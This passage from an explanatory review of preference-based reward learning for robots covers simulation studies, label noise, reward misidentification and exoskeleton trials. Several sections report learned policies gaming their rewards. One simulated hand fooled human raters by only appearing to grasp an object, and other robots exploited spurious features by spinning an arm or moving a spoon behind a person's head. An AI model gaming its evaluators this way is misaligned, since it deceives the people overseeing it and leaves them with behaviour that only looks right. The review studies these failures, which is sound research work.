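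Ranking produced better models of people's preferences than pairwise comparisons did, and people also liked it most. Placing a new option takes more thought as the list grows, so ranking's popularity is evidence that people don't always favour the simplest question. But jobs on a page are easy to reread, while ranking robot movements would mean remembering or replaying a growing number of videos.

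### Useful questions get harder

A robot doesn't learn enough from easy pairs alone. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk, which at first mostly falls over. Anyone can see that standing is better than lying on the ground, but if all the labels come from pairs like this, the robot learns to stand still. It also needs labels for less obvious pairs, such as crawling forward versus lying still.

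Questions chosen by information gain don't stay easy for long. The method selects pairs for which the candidates confidently predict opposite answers, and there are plenty of these at the beginning. As answers rule out candidates, the remaining ones become more alike and predict the same answer for every obvious pair. Suppose two equally likely candidates are left, and on the best available pair one predicts $A$ with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. The answer then provides only about 0.03 bits, compared with 0.71 for the easy pair at the stove, and the person will pick the clip they like less 40% of the time.

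With simulated teachers, choosing questions by information gain reduced mistakes mostly in the early questions. People using the system of Lyu and colleagues got faster with practice but slowed slightly towards the end, possibly because the remaining pairs were harder.

Bıyık and colleagues suggest weighing the information each question offers against the burden of answering it, such as the time it takes, and stopping when no remaining pair offers enough information to justify that burden. In their simulations, this rule stopped the questions close to the best point. Using it with real people means deciding how much information a question must offer to justify a minute of someone's time. That threshold is likely to be lower for a robot that carries knives than for one that tosses objects into baskets.

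## Simulation studies: how many labels are needed and how learned rewards go wrong

Most research on how many labels a robot needs uses simulated teachers instead of people, which saves a lot of time. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, ran each experiment ten times. In one experiment, a simulated walking robot learned from 1,400 labels in each run. At four seconds a label, people would have needed almost 16 hours to label all ten runs. Researchers also know a simulated teacher's reward function, so they can measure how well the trained robot satisfies it, which they can't do with a person's preferences.

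Simulated teachers are useful for questions about quantity, such as how performance changes with the number of labels or the share of wrong ones, but they are a poor guide to how people behave. They don't get tired, misunderstand the question or change their standards, as one person did after seeing the robot pick up a fallen can. They calculate rewards from exact positions and speeds, so they can separate two clips that look identical on a screen. They usually judge by partial return, which is also the assumption built into the learning software, although Knox and colleagues found that regret describes people's preferences better. And because an engineer wrote the teacher's reward function, it contains no implicit preferences for the robot to learn.

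### Exploring first and reusing old attempts

At the start of ordinary training, the robot moves at random. Most pairs of clips then show two kinds of aimless twitching, which are hard to judge and teach the robot little. PEBBLE has the robot explore before anyone labels anything. During this phase, the robot gets a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{explore}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert,$$

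where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest to $s$ of all the states the robot has visited. The reward is high when even the nearby states are far away, so the robot learns to move in many different ways. The first clips a person sees are then more varied.

PEBBLE also makes better use of the robot's practice. Christiano and colleagues used learning algorithms that train only on recent attempts, because each update to the reward model outdates the rewards recorded for older ones. PEBBLE keeps every attempt and recalculates all the rewards whenever the reward model changes, so the policy can keep learning from old attempts.

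On three simulated walking and running robots, 1,400 labels were enough for PEBBLE to match the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, even with up to 2,100 labels, did worse than its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward. On a four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards improved performance a lot, and exploring first improved it further. Tasks with a robot arm needed far more labels, up to 50,000 for some, which would take one person about 56 hours to provide.

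Lee and colleagues also labelled some clips themselves. They taught Hopper to backflip with 50 labels, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900, and taught the four-legged robot to wave a leg with 200. With another 200, they taught a two-legged robot to walk on both legs. The benchmark's hand-written reward had given top scores to a robot that walked on only one leg. Lee and colleagues had designed the method, so other people might need more labels.

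### Learning from earlier tasks

A reward model for a new task usually starts from random weights, even if the robot has already learned similar tasks. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used earlier tasks to find better starting weights. If $D_i$ is the set of labels for earlier task $i$ and $L$ is the loss, their software looks for the weights $\psi$ that minimise

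$$\sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big).$$

The term $\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i)$ gives the weights after a small adjustment, with step size $\alpha$, to fit the labels for task $i$. The software therefore searches for weights that work well after a small adjustment, even if they don't work well before it. For a new task, the software adjusts the weights in the same way to fit the new labels. Each time more labels arrive, it returns to the starting weights and readjusts them using all the labels so far. A version without this reset did worse.

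Hejna and Sadigh trained a reward model on ten tasks with a simulated arm, then tested it on six others with a twentieth of the labels that PEBBLE had originally used. They used 200 labels for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer, and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. With their method, the arm succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few labels.

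This counts only the labels for the new task. Each of the ten earlier tasks had 25 variations with 6,000 simulated labels each, or 1.5 million labels in total. These labels required no human effort because the researchers already had the reward functions. Where no reward function exists, Hejna and Sadigh suggest labelling behaviour according to the task the robot was trained for. For a door-opening task, for example, software can mark the behaviour of a robot trained to open doors as better than that of a robot trained for something else. The researchers expect their method to do worse than starting from scratch if the new task is very unlike the earlier ones.

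Because the method needed so few labels, the researchers could also test it with people. One person familiar with preference-based reinforcement learning trained simulated robots on four tasks, using 36 to 100 labels for each. The longest session took about an hour, including the time the robots spent training. The software picked the pairs its reward models disagreed about most, and those clips often looked identical to a person, a problem that had not appeared with simulated teachers. The researchers added a "skip" button and, for the arm tasks, chose half of the pairs at random.

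Four people then each used 48 labels to train a simulated arm to reach a target. The method worked well as long as a person's answers matched the intended reward at least about 75% of the time. Four people are too few to locate this limit precisely, but the error rates of 6% to 13% found in earlier labelling experiments are below the roughly 25% it allows.

### Practising in a learned model

Fewer labels don't necessarily mean fewer attempts by the robot. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce these attempts with a dynamics model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The robot explores first, and the software then trains the network on what happened.

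To choose an action, the software proposes many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and scores the predictions with the reward model. It then generates new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats. The trajectories are poor in the early rounds and improve in later ones, so together they provide a varied set of clips. People compare these predicted trajectories without the robot having to perform them.

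In a simple maze, the two methods needed the following to reach the goal in all 16 test runs:

| | PEBBLE | Learned dynamics model |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 60 | 60 |
| Exploratory runs | 150 | 1,000 |
| Practice runs | 200 | 30 |

The dynamics model greatly reduced practice but not the number of labels, and it needed more runs overall (1,030 compared with 350). It becomes worthwhile when several people train the same robot, because how the robot moves doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. If both methods reuse their exploratory runs, each needs 1,150 runs for five users, and the dynamics model needs fewer for six or more.

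Two demonstrations reduced the practice needed in this maze to 18 runs. The software trained a policy on the demonstrations, ran it inside the dynamics model with varying amounts of random movement, and labelled the less random versions as better. In a harder task, the robot had only camera images of the maze. With 1,000 labels, Liu and colleagues' method reached the goal in 25% of tests, while PEBBLE never reached it. Adding ten demonstrations raised the method's success rate to 69%.

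All of these labels came from a simulated teacher that made no mistakes and skipped pairs that were too close to call. People would also have to rely on the network's predictions. If it fails to predict a collision, someone may approve a movement that is dangerous in reality. Exploratory runs on physical robots can also be dangerous.

### Reward models trained on many robots

Recent projects train reward models to work across many robots and tasks. *RoboReward* (2026) does this with vision-language models, which process images and text together. Its larger model, with 8 billion parameters, had the best overall accuracy of 22 models tested on recordings of real robots with human-checked labels, beating much larger general-purpose models. More accurate reward models also trained better policies, both in simulation and on physical robots. But accuracy varied a great deal between types of robot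 and between scenes, and even small mistakes in the reward could affect what a robot learned. *Large Reward Models* (2026) also uses vision-language models to generate rewards. It cites several similar projects, including Robometer, which trains a general-purpose reward model on comparisons of trajectories.

A vision-language model can also answer the comparisons itself, as in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*. This makes labels very cheap, but they may not record what the person who has to live with the robot wants. It hardly matters who judges whether a drawer is open, but a model's judgment of how close a robot arm should pass to a guest will depend on whoever wrote its instructions and on what it learned from its training data. Even a large set of machine-generated labels contains no information about what the person living with the robot prefers unless someone asks that person.

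Pretraining can pass on preferences in the same way. In Hejna and Sadigh's door-closing task, the earlier reward functions encouraged the arm to grasp the handle before closing the door. PEBBLE was not pretrained on those functions, and its arm could close the door by slamming into it. The inherited preference seems sensible here, but it came from the people who designed the benchmark, not from the person giving the labels.

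Collecting labels from many people doesn't necessarily produce a compromise either. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) studied what happens when people with different goals label clips for a single reward model. They prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the labels, the model will rank every trajectory as that group does, even where other people disagree. The share that guarantees this is between half and nearly all of the labels, and it is smaller when the group sees a wide gap between the trajectories that people disagree about. In one simulation, most of the labels came from users who wanted a robot to stay still, and a tenth as many from users who wanted it to move fast. The reward model overrated staying still.

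### Teachers that make mistakes

A teacher that is always right makes a method look better than it would with people. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore built a benchmark in which simulated teachers have one fault at a time:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Random mistakes | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
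| Noisy | Follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it makes most of its mistakes on close pairs |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next step |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips fall below a set reward |
| Ties | Answers "equal" if the totals are close |

The short-sighted teacher represents someone who mostly remembers how a clip ended. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten get about 65% of the weight, and the first step gets less than 1% of the final step's weight.

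The researchers tested PEBBLE and the updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking robots and two arm tasks. Both methods often performed poorly with the teacher that made random mistakes and with the noisy teacher. Skipped questions and ties did little harm, and on the four-legged robot they led to better results than a perfect teacher that always picked a clip. This supports letting people decline to choose, as the "about equal" button does. Lee and colleagues do not list short-sightedness among the faults that caused trouble.

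*B-Pref* also illustrates that useful questions can be hard to answer. On the four-legged robot, choosing the pairs that the software was most uncertain about gave the best results, although the teacher called more of these pairs equal.

Label smoothing is meant to limit the damage from wrong labels by training the reward model as if every label were slightly uncertain, but it didn't help in *B-Pref*. RIME, which Cheng, Xiong and colleagues published in 2024, filters the labels instead. It keeps a label if the current reward model assigns it a reasonably high probability, reverses it if the probability is extremely low, and discards it otherwise.

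Filtering works when the reward model is already roughly right, but a correct label about something the model has missed can look like a mistake. Suppose the model has learned to value speed and gives the faster of two clips a total reward 8 points higher. A host picks the slower clip because the faster arm reached across a guest. The Bradley-Terry formula gives that answer a probability of about one in 3,000, so a filter might reverse the label and erase the evidence of an implicit preference. A simulated teacher that makes random mistakes can't expose this weakness, because once the model has learned the teacher's reward function, every surprising label is wrong.

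### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

A reward model can predict almost every label correctly and still train a robot to behave badly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) calls this reward misidentification. It often happens because something irrelevant is correlated with what the person cares about. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar failure in the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right during training, so a program can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin.

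Tien and colleagues studied three simulated tasks: moving a small two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They produced trajectories of varying quality by mixing different amounts of random movement into expert behaviour. A perfect simulated teacher then compared all the possible pairs. The reward model had access to everything that affected the true reward. The table gives its accuracy on new pairs and how often the trained robot succeeded:

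| | Reacher | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs, 52,326 labels | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success, 780 labels | 4.0% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Success, 7,140 labels | 5.3% | 43.7% | 0.3% |
| Success, 52,326 labels | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success, true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher total to the bad behaviour than to the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward. The bad behaviour therefore came from the learned reward, not from poor policy training.

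The feeding task shows how this can happen even when every label is correct. Let $x$ be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the mouth, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. A correct reward for distance is $-|x|$, which is highest at the mouth. But nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, where $-|x|$ and $x$ are equal, so a reward model that uses $x$ predicts those labels perfectly. If the spoon is 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the correct reward is −20 and the learned one is +20. The robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head, and even behind it.

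In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast instead of reaching for the target. High joint speeds had coincided with high rewards slightly more often than not in the training data, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. If, for example, the weight were 0.1 and speeds in the training data ranged from 0 to 1, speed would change the reward by at most 0.1 per step, which is rarely enough to change which clip wins. But a policy that spins the arm at a speed of 50 would gain 5 points per step. Policy training favors whatever behavior scores highest, so a tiny error in the reward model can become the main source of reward.

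Testing the reward model on more pairs of the same kind won't reveal this, because those pairs contain no fast spinning and hardly any cases of a spoon behind a head. In some of the experiments, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than one with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved results on Reacher. It didn't help with feeding, where the model misused a relevant input, the spoon's position. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, success fell from 97.3% when the reward model had all the relevant information to 4.0% when it had no information about the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without information about the food, so the task was possible, but the reward model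 couldn't learn what the labels depended on. Someone's preference may likewise depend on something the robot's sensors don't record.

Mistakes in the labels also made misidentification worse, often without reducing accuracy on new pairs. In one experiment with fewer than 3% of the labels wrong, adding labels seemed to make the robot's behaviour worse. Skipping pairs of bad clips was also harmful, unlike in *B-Pref*, possibly because the teacher in *B-Pref* kept labelling new behaviour as the robot learned, whereas here all the labels came beforehand. A reward model that has not been trained on which of two bad clips is worse may score new kinds of bad behaviour unreliably.

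Tien and colleagues tried two general remedies. They first penalised the policy for moving away from the kinds of behaviour in the training data, but this made the results worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. They also collected labels on the robot's latest behaviour for 50 rounds, but its behaviour remained poor even though the reward model had very low error on test pairs. Labelling during training may therefore not always correct a reward model, although the researchers describe the test as preliminary. A more specific remedy worked well for scratching. They gave the reward model an extra input that recorded whether the robot had just made a successful scratch, but this required someone to know that scratching mattered and write a program to detect it.

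The researchers chose these tasks because they show the problem, so the results don't indicate how common it is. For a simulated running robot rewarded almost entirely for forward speed, the learned reward was clearly wrong only with the smallest set of labels. The risk seems greater when a task depends on several things at once, as most household tasks do.

### A hand that only appeared to grasp

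In the feeding task, the reward model learned the wrong reward from correct labels. Labels can also be wrong because a person can't see what happened. *Learning from Human Preferences*, OpenAI's 2017 blog post about the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. People watching the clips approved of this, and the robot learned to do it.

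More labels from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake, and agreement between labellers wouldn't have revealed it, because they would all have seen the same misleading view. The researchers added thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. A simulated teacher would not have made this mistake, because it uses the hand's actual position, so experiments with such teachers can't show how often robots learn behaviour that only looks right.

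### Adding reasons to the labels

A person could tell a robot which difference between two clips mattered to them if the robot can't work it out. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) add a short reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". Their method accepts ordinary sentences, whereas earlier methods that asked for reasons mostly relied on a fixed list of features.

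The software represents a clip as a list of numbers, $\phi$, and uses a language model to turn the description of the task and the reason into similar lists, $\theta$ and $\psi$. The clip's reward is $\phi \cdot \theta$. The software splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

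This divides the reward into $\phi_{\parallel} \cdot \theta$, which the stated reason explains, and $\phi_{\perp} \cdot \theta$, which covers everything else. Training requires the first part alone to predict the person's choice. One version of the method also pushes the second part to be equal for the two clips. A looser version only encourages the first part to account for more of the difference in reward between the clips than the second part does.

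In a simplified example, a person always prefers clips in which the robot picks up the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube is always red. Suppose an ordinary reward model gives 2 points for a large cube, 1 for a small one, 3 for red and 0 for blue. It predicts every label correctly, because the large red cube gets 5 points and the small blue one gets 1. If the colours are swapped, the large blue cube gets 2 points and the small red one gets 4, so the model scores the wrong cube higher. If the person also gives the reason "the cube is larger", training pushes the points for red and blue towards the same value, so that size determines which cube scores higher.

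Hwang and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that had to pick up the larger cube or put it in place. The larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. They trained each reward model on both tasks, with 1,000 labels per task, and then swapped the colours. The table compares an ordinary reward model with the stricter version of their method:

| Correct predictions after the colours were swapped | Without reasons | With reasons |
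|---|---|---|
| Picking | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Placing | 82.0% | 94.0% |

The ordinary model had predicted at least 95% of labels correctly in both tasks before the swap. Colour was even more misleading when the models worked from camera images. In a similar experiment that combined picking with pushing, the ordinary model was right only 16.7% of the time on the picking task after the swap, far below chance. Adding reasons raised this to 70.7%. Policies trained with the improved rewards generally succeeded more often too. Reasons didn't help everywhere, though. When the researchers trained on four tasks without camera images, the ordinary model was better at one of them, pulling the larger cube (90.7% compared with 86.0%).

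People might not have to explain every answer. When only a quarter of the labels had reasons, accuracy on the picking task was still 78.3%. Varying the wording of the reasons did not reduce accuracy, and it slightly improved accuracy on the picking task. The method also helped with a new task for which it had no labels, picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, where accuracy was 66.3% with reasons and 54.7% without. However, a model that is wrong about one pair in three is still poorly suited to training a robot.

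All the labels and reasons in these experiments came from software that knew the true reward. In the cube tasks, the stated reason was always correct and complete. With people, the method carries the same risk as that of Peng and colleagues. If someone leaves out or misjudges part of their reason, the reward model may learn to ignore something that matters to them. The looser version leaves more room for reasons a person didn't mention. In another test, where the reasons varied and the researchers swapped the background colours, it predicted 79.3% of labels correctly for pushing an object and 90.0% for pushing it around a wall, compared with 71.3% and 76.0% for the stricter version.

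## Trials on physical robots

On a physical robot, every attempt takes time and a bad one can break something, so researchers have mostly kept the learning problem small. In most trials, the robot chooses among movements or settings that engineers have already worked out, rather than learning to move from scratch, so a few dozen human comparisons can be enough.

### Improving on a proposed movement

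In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) had people teach Baxter, an assembly-line robot, to move groceries across a checkout. How the robot should move depended on the object and its surroundings. An egg carton should stay upright, heavy items shouldn't pass over fragile ones, and a knife should stay well away from people.

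For each task, a planner generated a set of trajectories, and the software ranked them by its current estimate of the person's preferences. The person could re-rank them by watching them in order in a simulator and clicking the first one that was better than the top-ranked one. Or they could take hold of the real arm, whose motors cancelled its weight, and move one point on its path. Either way, the software learned that one trajectory was better than another, as it would from a comparison, and the person never had to find or perform the best movement.

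The software scored each trajectory as a weighted sum of its features, $\phi$, and updated the weights $w$ after each response:

$$w \leftarrow w + \phi(\text{improved}) - \phi(\text{proposed}).$$

Suppose the robot proposes to carry a knife 5 centimetres from a vase, and the person moves the path to 20 centimetres away. The weight on distance rises by 15, and the weights on features that didn't change stay the same.

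The improvements can be small. If each response closes, on average, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the proposed trajectory and the best one, the average shortfall after $T$ responses is at most proportional to $1/(\alpha\sqrt{T})$. Someone who closes only a tenth of the gap each time therefore needs 100 times as many responses to get the same guarantee as someone who always supplies the best trajectory.

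Five people from outside the project each trained the robot on ten tasks, continuing until they were satisfied with its top-ranked trajectory. Each task took an average of 5.5 minutes, with about three re-rankings and two hand corrections. They mostly used re-ranking for the easier tasks and relied more on hand corrections as the tasks got harder. Re-ranking helps little when every trajectory near the top of the list is bad.

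Within five responses, the participants' training overtook the comparison condition, a ranking program trained beforehand on an expert's scores. The participants judged the results themselves on a scale from 1 to 5, giving their own trajectories an average of 3.8 and other participants' trajectories 3.6. Two of the five preferred other people's trajectories to their own. The study is therefore good evidence that newcomers can train an arm to a reasonable standard in minutes, but weak evidence that the robot learned individual tastes. The researchers also helped the software by telling it which objects were fragile, sharp or hot.

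### Comparing by feel

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame, worn on the body, that moves or assists the legs. A wearer can feel which of two gaits, or ways of walking, is more comfortable but can't write the difference as a formula. Wearers also can't easily demonstrate a comfortable gait when the exoskeleton does the walking, as with Atalante, which is designed for people with impaired leg movement. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, measured how much energy Atalante's wearers used, but this gave no information about which gaits they preferred, because walking in it takes no effort.

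They had three able-bodied people compare step lengths instead. The software estimated how much each person liked 15 lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres, assuming that similar lengths feel similar. Before each walk, it randomly drew one set of estimates that fitted the answers so far and chose the length that scored highest in it. This made it try many lengths at first and return to the favourites later. After each walk, the wearer said whether it was better or worse than the one before, and could ask for longer or shorter steps. The researchers didn't ask about earlier walks because people had trouble remembering more than two.

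After 20 walks, each person tried the lengths with the highest, middle and lowest predicted appeal, without knowing which was which, and ranked them. All three people's rankings matched the predictions. This would happen by chance one time in 216, although a favourite and a least favourite are easier to rank than two good options.

Later trials tuned several settings at once. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) tuned six features of Atalante's gait, including step width and pelvis tilt. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) combined comparisons with ratings. Two other trials tuned the timing and strength of assistance from lighter hip exoskeletons, which assist the wearer's own walking. These were *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025) and *Personalized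 Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Trial | People | Settings tuned | Comparisons each | How the predictions held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues | 3 | 1 | Up to 19 | All three blind rankings matched |
| *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* | 6 | 6 | Up to 29 | Wearers chose the predicted best gait over a random one 20 times out of 24 |
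| Li and colleagues | 3 | 4 | Up to 29, plus 30 ratings | Most new ratings fell within one category of the prediction |
| Ramella and colleagues | 8 | 6 | 12 | Most wearers chose the learned setting over altered versions, but the check failed for four when one kind of timing changed |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 6 | 20 | Wearers chose the learned setting over random ones 90.7% of the time |

These trials got useful results from few comparisons, but their averages include some failures. In the six-person trial, four people chose the predicted best gait every time, one chose it three times out of four, and the sixth chose it only one time out of four. Li and colleagues' result is also weaker than it sounds. Their scale had four categories, from "very bad" to "good", so software that always predicted "neutral" would be within one category of every answer except "very bad".

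Beating a random setting is also an easy test, because a sensible standard setting might do so too. *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* describes a harder test, in which one participant tuned an artificial ankle by judging each setting as better or worse than the last. The participant then ranked the learned setting, a standard setting and the setting the search had started from, and liked the starting one most. This is a single case, but a comparison with random settings can't detect this kind of failure. Liu and colleagues also report that people used about 15% less energy with the learned assistance than when walking without the exoskeleton. That test involved only two or three people and no standard setting, so the saving may come from the assistance itself rather than from fitting it to each person.

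People can also tune an exoskeleton quickly by adjusting its settings themselves. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, 11 healthy people adjusted four settings of a hip exoskeleton and found a combination they liked in about 11 minutes, after trying about 30. Sessions in the trial by Liu and colleagues averaged about 21 minutes, though these covered six settings and included the final check. If people can feel what each setting does, adjusting it directly may be easier than making a series of comparisons. Comparisons have a clearer advantage when there are many settings or when their effects are hard to predict.

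### Preferences that one formula can't capture

The exoskeleton trials provide some of the best evidence that people apply criteria nobody has written down. After the six-person Atalante trial, the researchers checked whether standard formulas for stable walking could predict the wearers' choices. One formula favoured dynamic walking, in which the body moves well ahead of or behind its point of support. It predicted every choice two people made, but only one in eight of another person's choices. A formula with the opposite aim, keeping the body's weight close to its point of support, predicted all of that person's choices. Building either formula into the exoskeleton would have made it uncomfortable for at least one wearer.

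Ramella and colleagues calculated how much of the exoskeleton's power went into moving the leg and how much worked against it. Wearers consistently chose assistance that wasted less power working against the leg, although nobody had asked them to judge this and they had probably not thought about it. They may have felt only that one of the two settings resisted their legs. Comparisons let them act on that feeling without having to explain it. However, the software could learn only part of such a preference, because it treated more of each feature as always better or always worse. It could not represent a preference for a moderate push over both a weak and a strong one.

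Li and colleagues also asked for something that comparisons can't provide. Wearers rated a gait "very bad" if it felt so unsafe or uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat it. The software tried a gait $a$ only if

$$\hat f(a) + \lambda\,\sigma(a) > b_1,$$

where $\hat f(a)$ is the gait's estimated appeal, $\sigma(a)$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, $b_1$ is the boundary of "very bad", and $\lambda$ controls how cautious the software is. In the trial, $\lambda$ was 0.45, so uncertain gaits got the benefit of the doubt. A gait estimated at 0.3 below the boundary, with an uncertainty of 1, would still pass. The researchers considered an occasional unpleasant walk acceptable. With a negative $\lambda$, the software would instead avoid gaits it was unsure about, which is what a robot needs if one mistake could injure someone.

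### Naming what is better

An exoskeleton wearer gives one overall answer about how a walk felt. On a household task, one attempt may be cleaner and the other gentler, and an overall answer doesn't show which quality decided the choice. Torne and colleagues designed Freeform Preference Learning to avoid this problem. Annotators watch two complete attempts side by side, name the qualities they want to compare, such as speed or care, and say which attempt is better on each.

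The software trains a single reward model on all these answers. Write $R(A \mid l_k)$ for the total that the model gives attempt $A$ in the respect named $l_k$. For a pair judged in $K$ respects, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2y_k - 1)\,[R(A \mid l_k) - R(B \mid l_k)]}},$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if the annotator preferred $A$ in that respect and 0 if they preferred $B$. This is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, added up over the named respects. The software discards any respect in which the annotator called the attempts equal.

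Suppose a robot has to put toast on a plate with a spatula. In attempt $A$, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. In attempt $B$, it places the toast neatly but picks it up with its gripper, which is unhygienic. If annotators split evenly on which is better overall, an ordinary reward model learns that the two are equally good. If the same annotators compare the attempts in each named respect, they can all agree that $A$ was cleaner and $B$ was better plated, and the model learns both.

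The reward model is a vision-language model that takes camera images and a question such as "What is the score for speed?" It already relates words by meaning, so it can treat "speed" and "fast" as similar without a fixed list.

The next step departs from the standard training loop. Instead of searching for behaviour with a high reward, the software trains the policy to imitate every recorded attempt, good or bad, with that attempt's scores attached. For an attempt $\tau$, it minimises

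$$-\sum_t \ln \pi\big(a_t \mid s_t,\, l_1, R(\tau \mid l_1), \dots, l_K, R(\tau \mid l_K)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, and it receives the scores as text. An attempt that used the gripper on the toast might come with "hygiene: −2.1". After training, someone asks for high scores, and the robot produces the kind of behaviour that went with them.

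Torne and colleagues tested this on four tasks with a Franka robot arm, giving each method 20 runs per task. All the methods could use demonstrations of varying quality where a task had them. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Method | Setting a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube into a chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 68 | 15 | 10 | 33 | 31 |
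| Also imitating successful attempts | 65 | 30 | 25 | 29 | 37 |
| One overall choice, same number of pairs | 64 | 0 | 25 | 43 | 33 |
| One overall choice, more pairs | 77 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 34 |
| Named respects | 94 | 70 | 55 | 81 | 75 |

The average gain is 38 percentage points over the next best method, which used no comparisons. The researchers designed the cube task to test whether someone can redirect a trained robot, which the other methods don't allow. Without that task, the averages are 73% and 40%, a gain of 33 points. With 20 runs each, some of the differences on individual tasks could be due to chance, such as in the shorts task, where the new method succeeded 11 times and the best alternative 6.

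For the toast task, the researchers collected 1,492 overall choices, compared with 295 pairs for the new method, so that the number of labels would be about equal. The robot trained on overall choices still succeeded only 10% of the time (fourth row of the table). Because five times as many pairs barely helped, the problem seems to be the question people were asked, as the researchers argue, rather than too few answers.

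Naming respects also made each label about 1.85 times faster to give, because people could give several labels after watching one pair of videos. But at five labels a pair, the typical number in the toast task, someone would spend about 2.7 times as long on each pair as they would making a single overall choice.

### What people can name once asked

For the toast task, the annotators chose their own names for the qualities they judged. They made 1,477 judgments about the 295 pairs, using 41 different names. Many were synonyms, and the researchers grouped them into six topics. Plating quality, hygiene and speed each accounted for more than 280 judgments, so the annotators considered all three for nearly every pair.

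In an ordinary comparison, an annotator might reject the attempt that used the gripper without saying why, and the concern about hygiene would stay implicit. But the annotators could name it as soon as the software asked. At least some of the knowledge that people seem unable to express is therefore knowledge that an ordinary comparison doesn't let them express. The exoskeleton wearers are a separate case, because they felt a difference but might not have been able to identify its cause.

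A criterion that nobody names may be lost, as it may be when people are asked for reasons. If a host prefers an attempt because the arm went round a guest, the host's overall choice partly reflects that preference, but judgments on the named criteria may not reflect it at all. Noticing a new criterion was also less likely in the other three tasks because the researchers fixed the names in advance, according to the paper's description of the labelling software.

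Separate scores also don't show how much each aspect matters. An overall choice between a fast attempt and a careful one shows whether the person values speed or care more in that case. With separate scores, as Torne and colleagues acknowledge, a person still has to choose how much speed and care to ask for when the robot is in use. This brings back part of the work of writing a reward function, but it lets the owner change the balance without retraining the robot. In a separate simulated task, the robot combined aspects in a new way. All its demonstrations of placing a part on the right-hand peg were slow, but it learned speed from the left-hand peg demonstrations and placed the part on the right-hand peg faster than in any demonstration on that peg.

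Other recent work applies preferences to robot manipulation without asking people about named respects. Torne and colleagues cite GRAPE (2024), which gets preferences by asking a vision-language model about particular steps of a task, and *How to Peel with a Knife* (2026), which uses the older approach of learning from one overall choice. Asking about steps, like asking about respects, makes each judgment more specific, though in GRAPE the judgments come from a model instead of the robot's owner.

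### Who took part, and for how long

The people who designed each new learning method also ran its trial. Torne and colleagues also served as the annotators, so they understood the method and could tell which kind of label they were giving. That may have helped them choose useful names. Someone who has never trained a robot might name fewer respects, or ones that the camera can't show.

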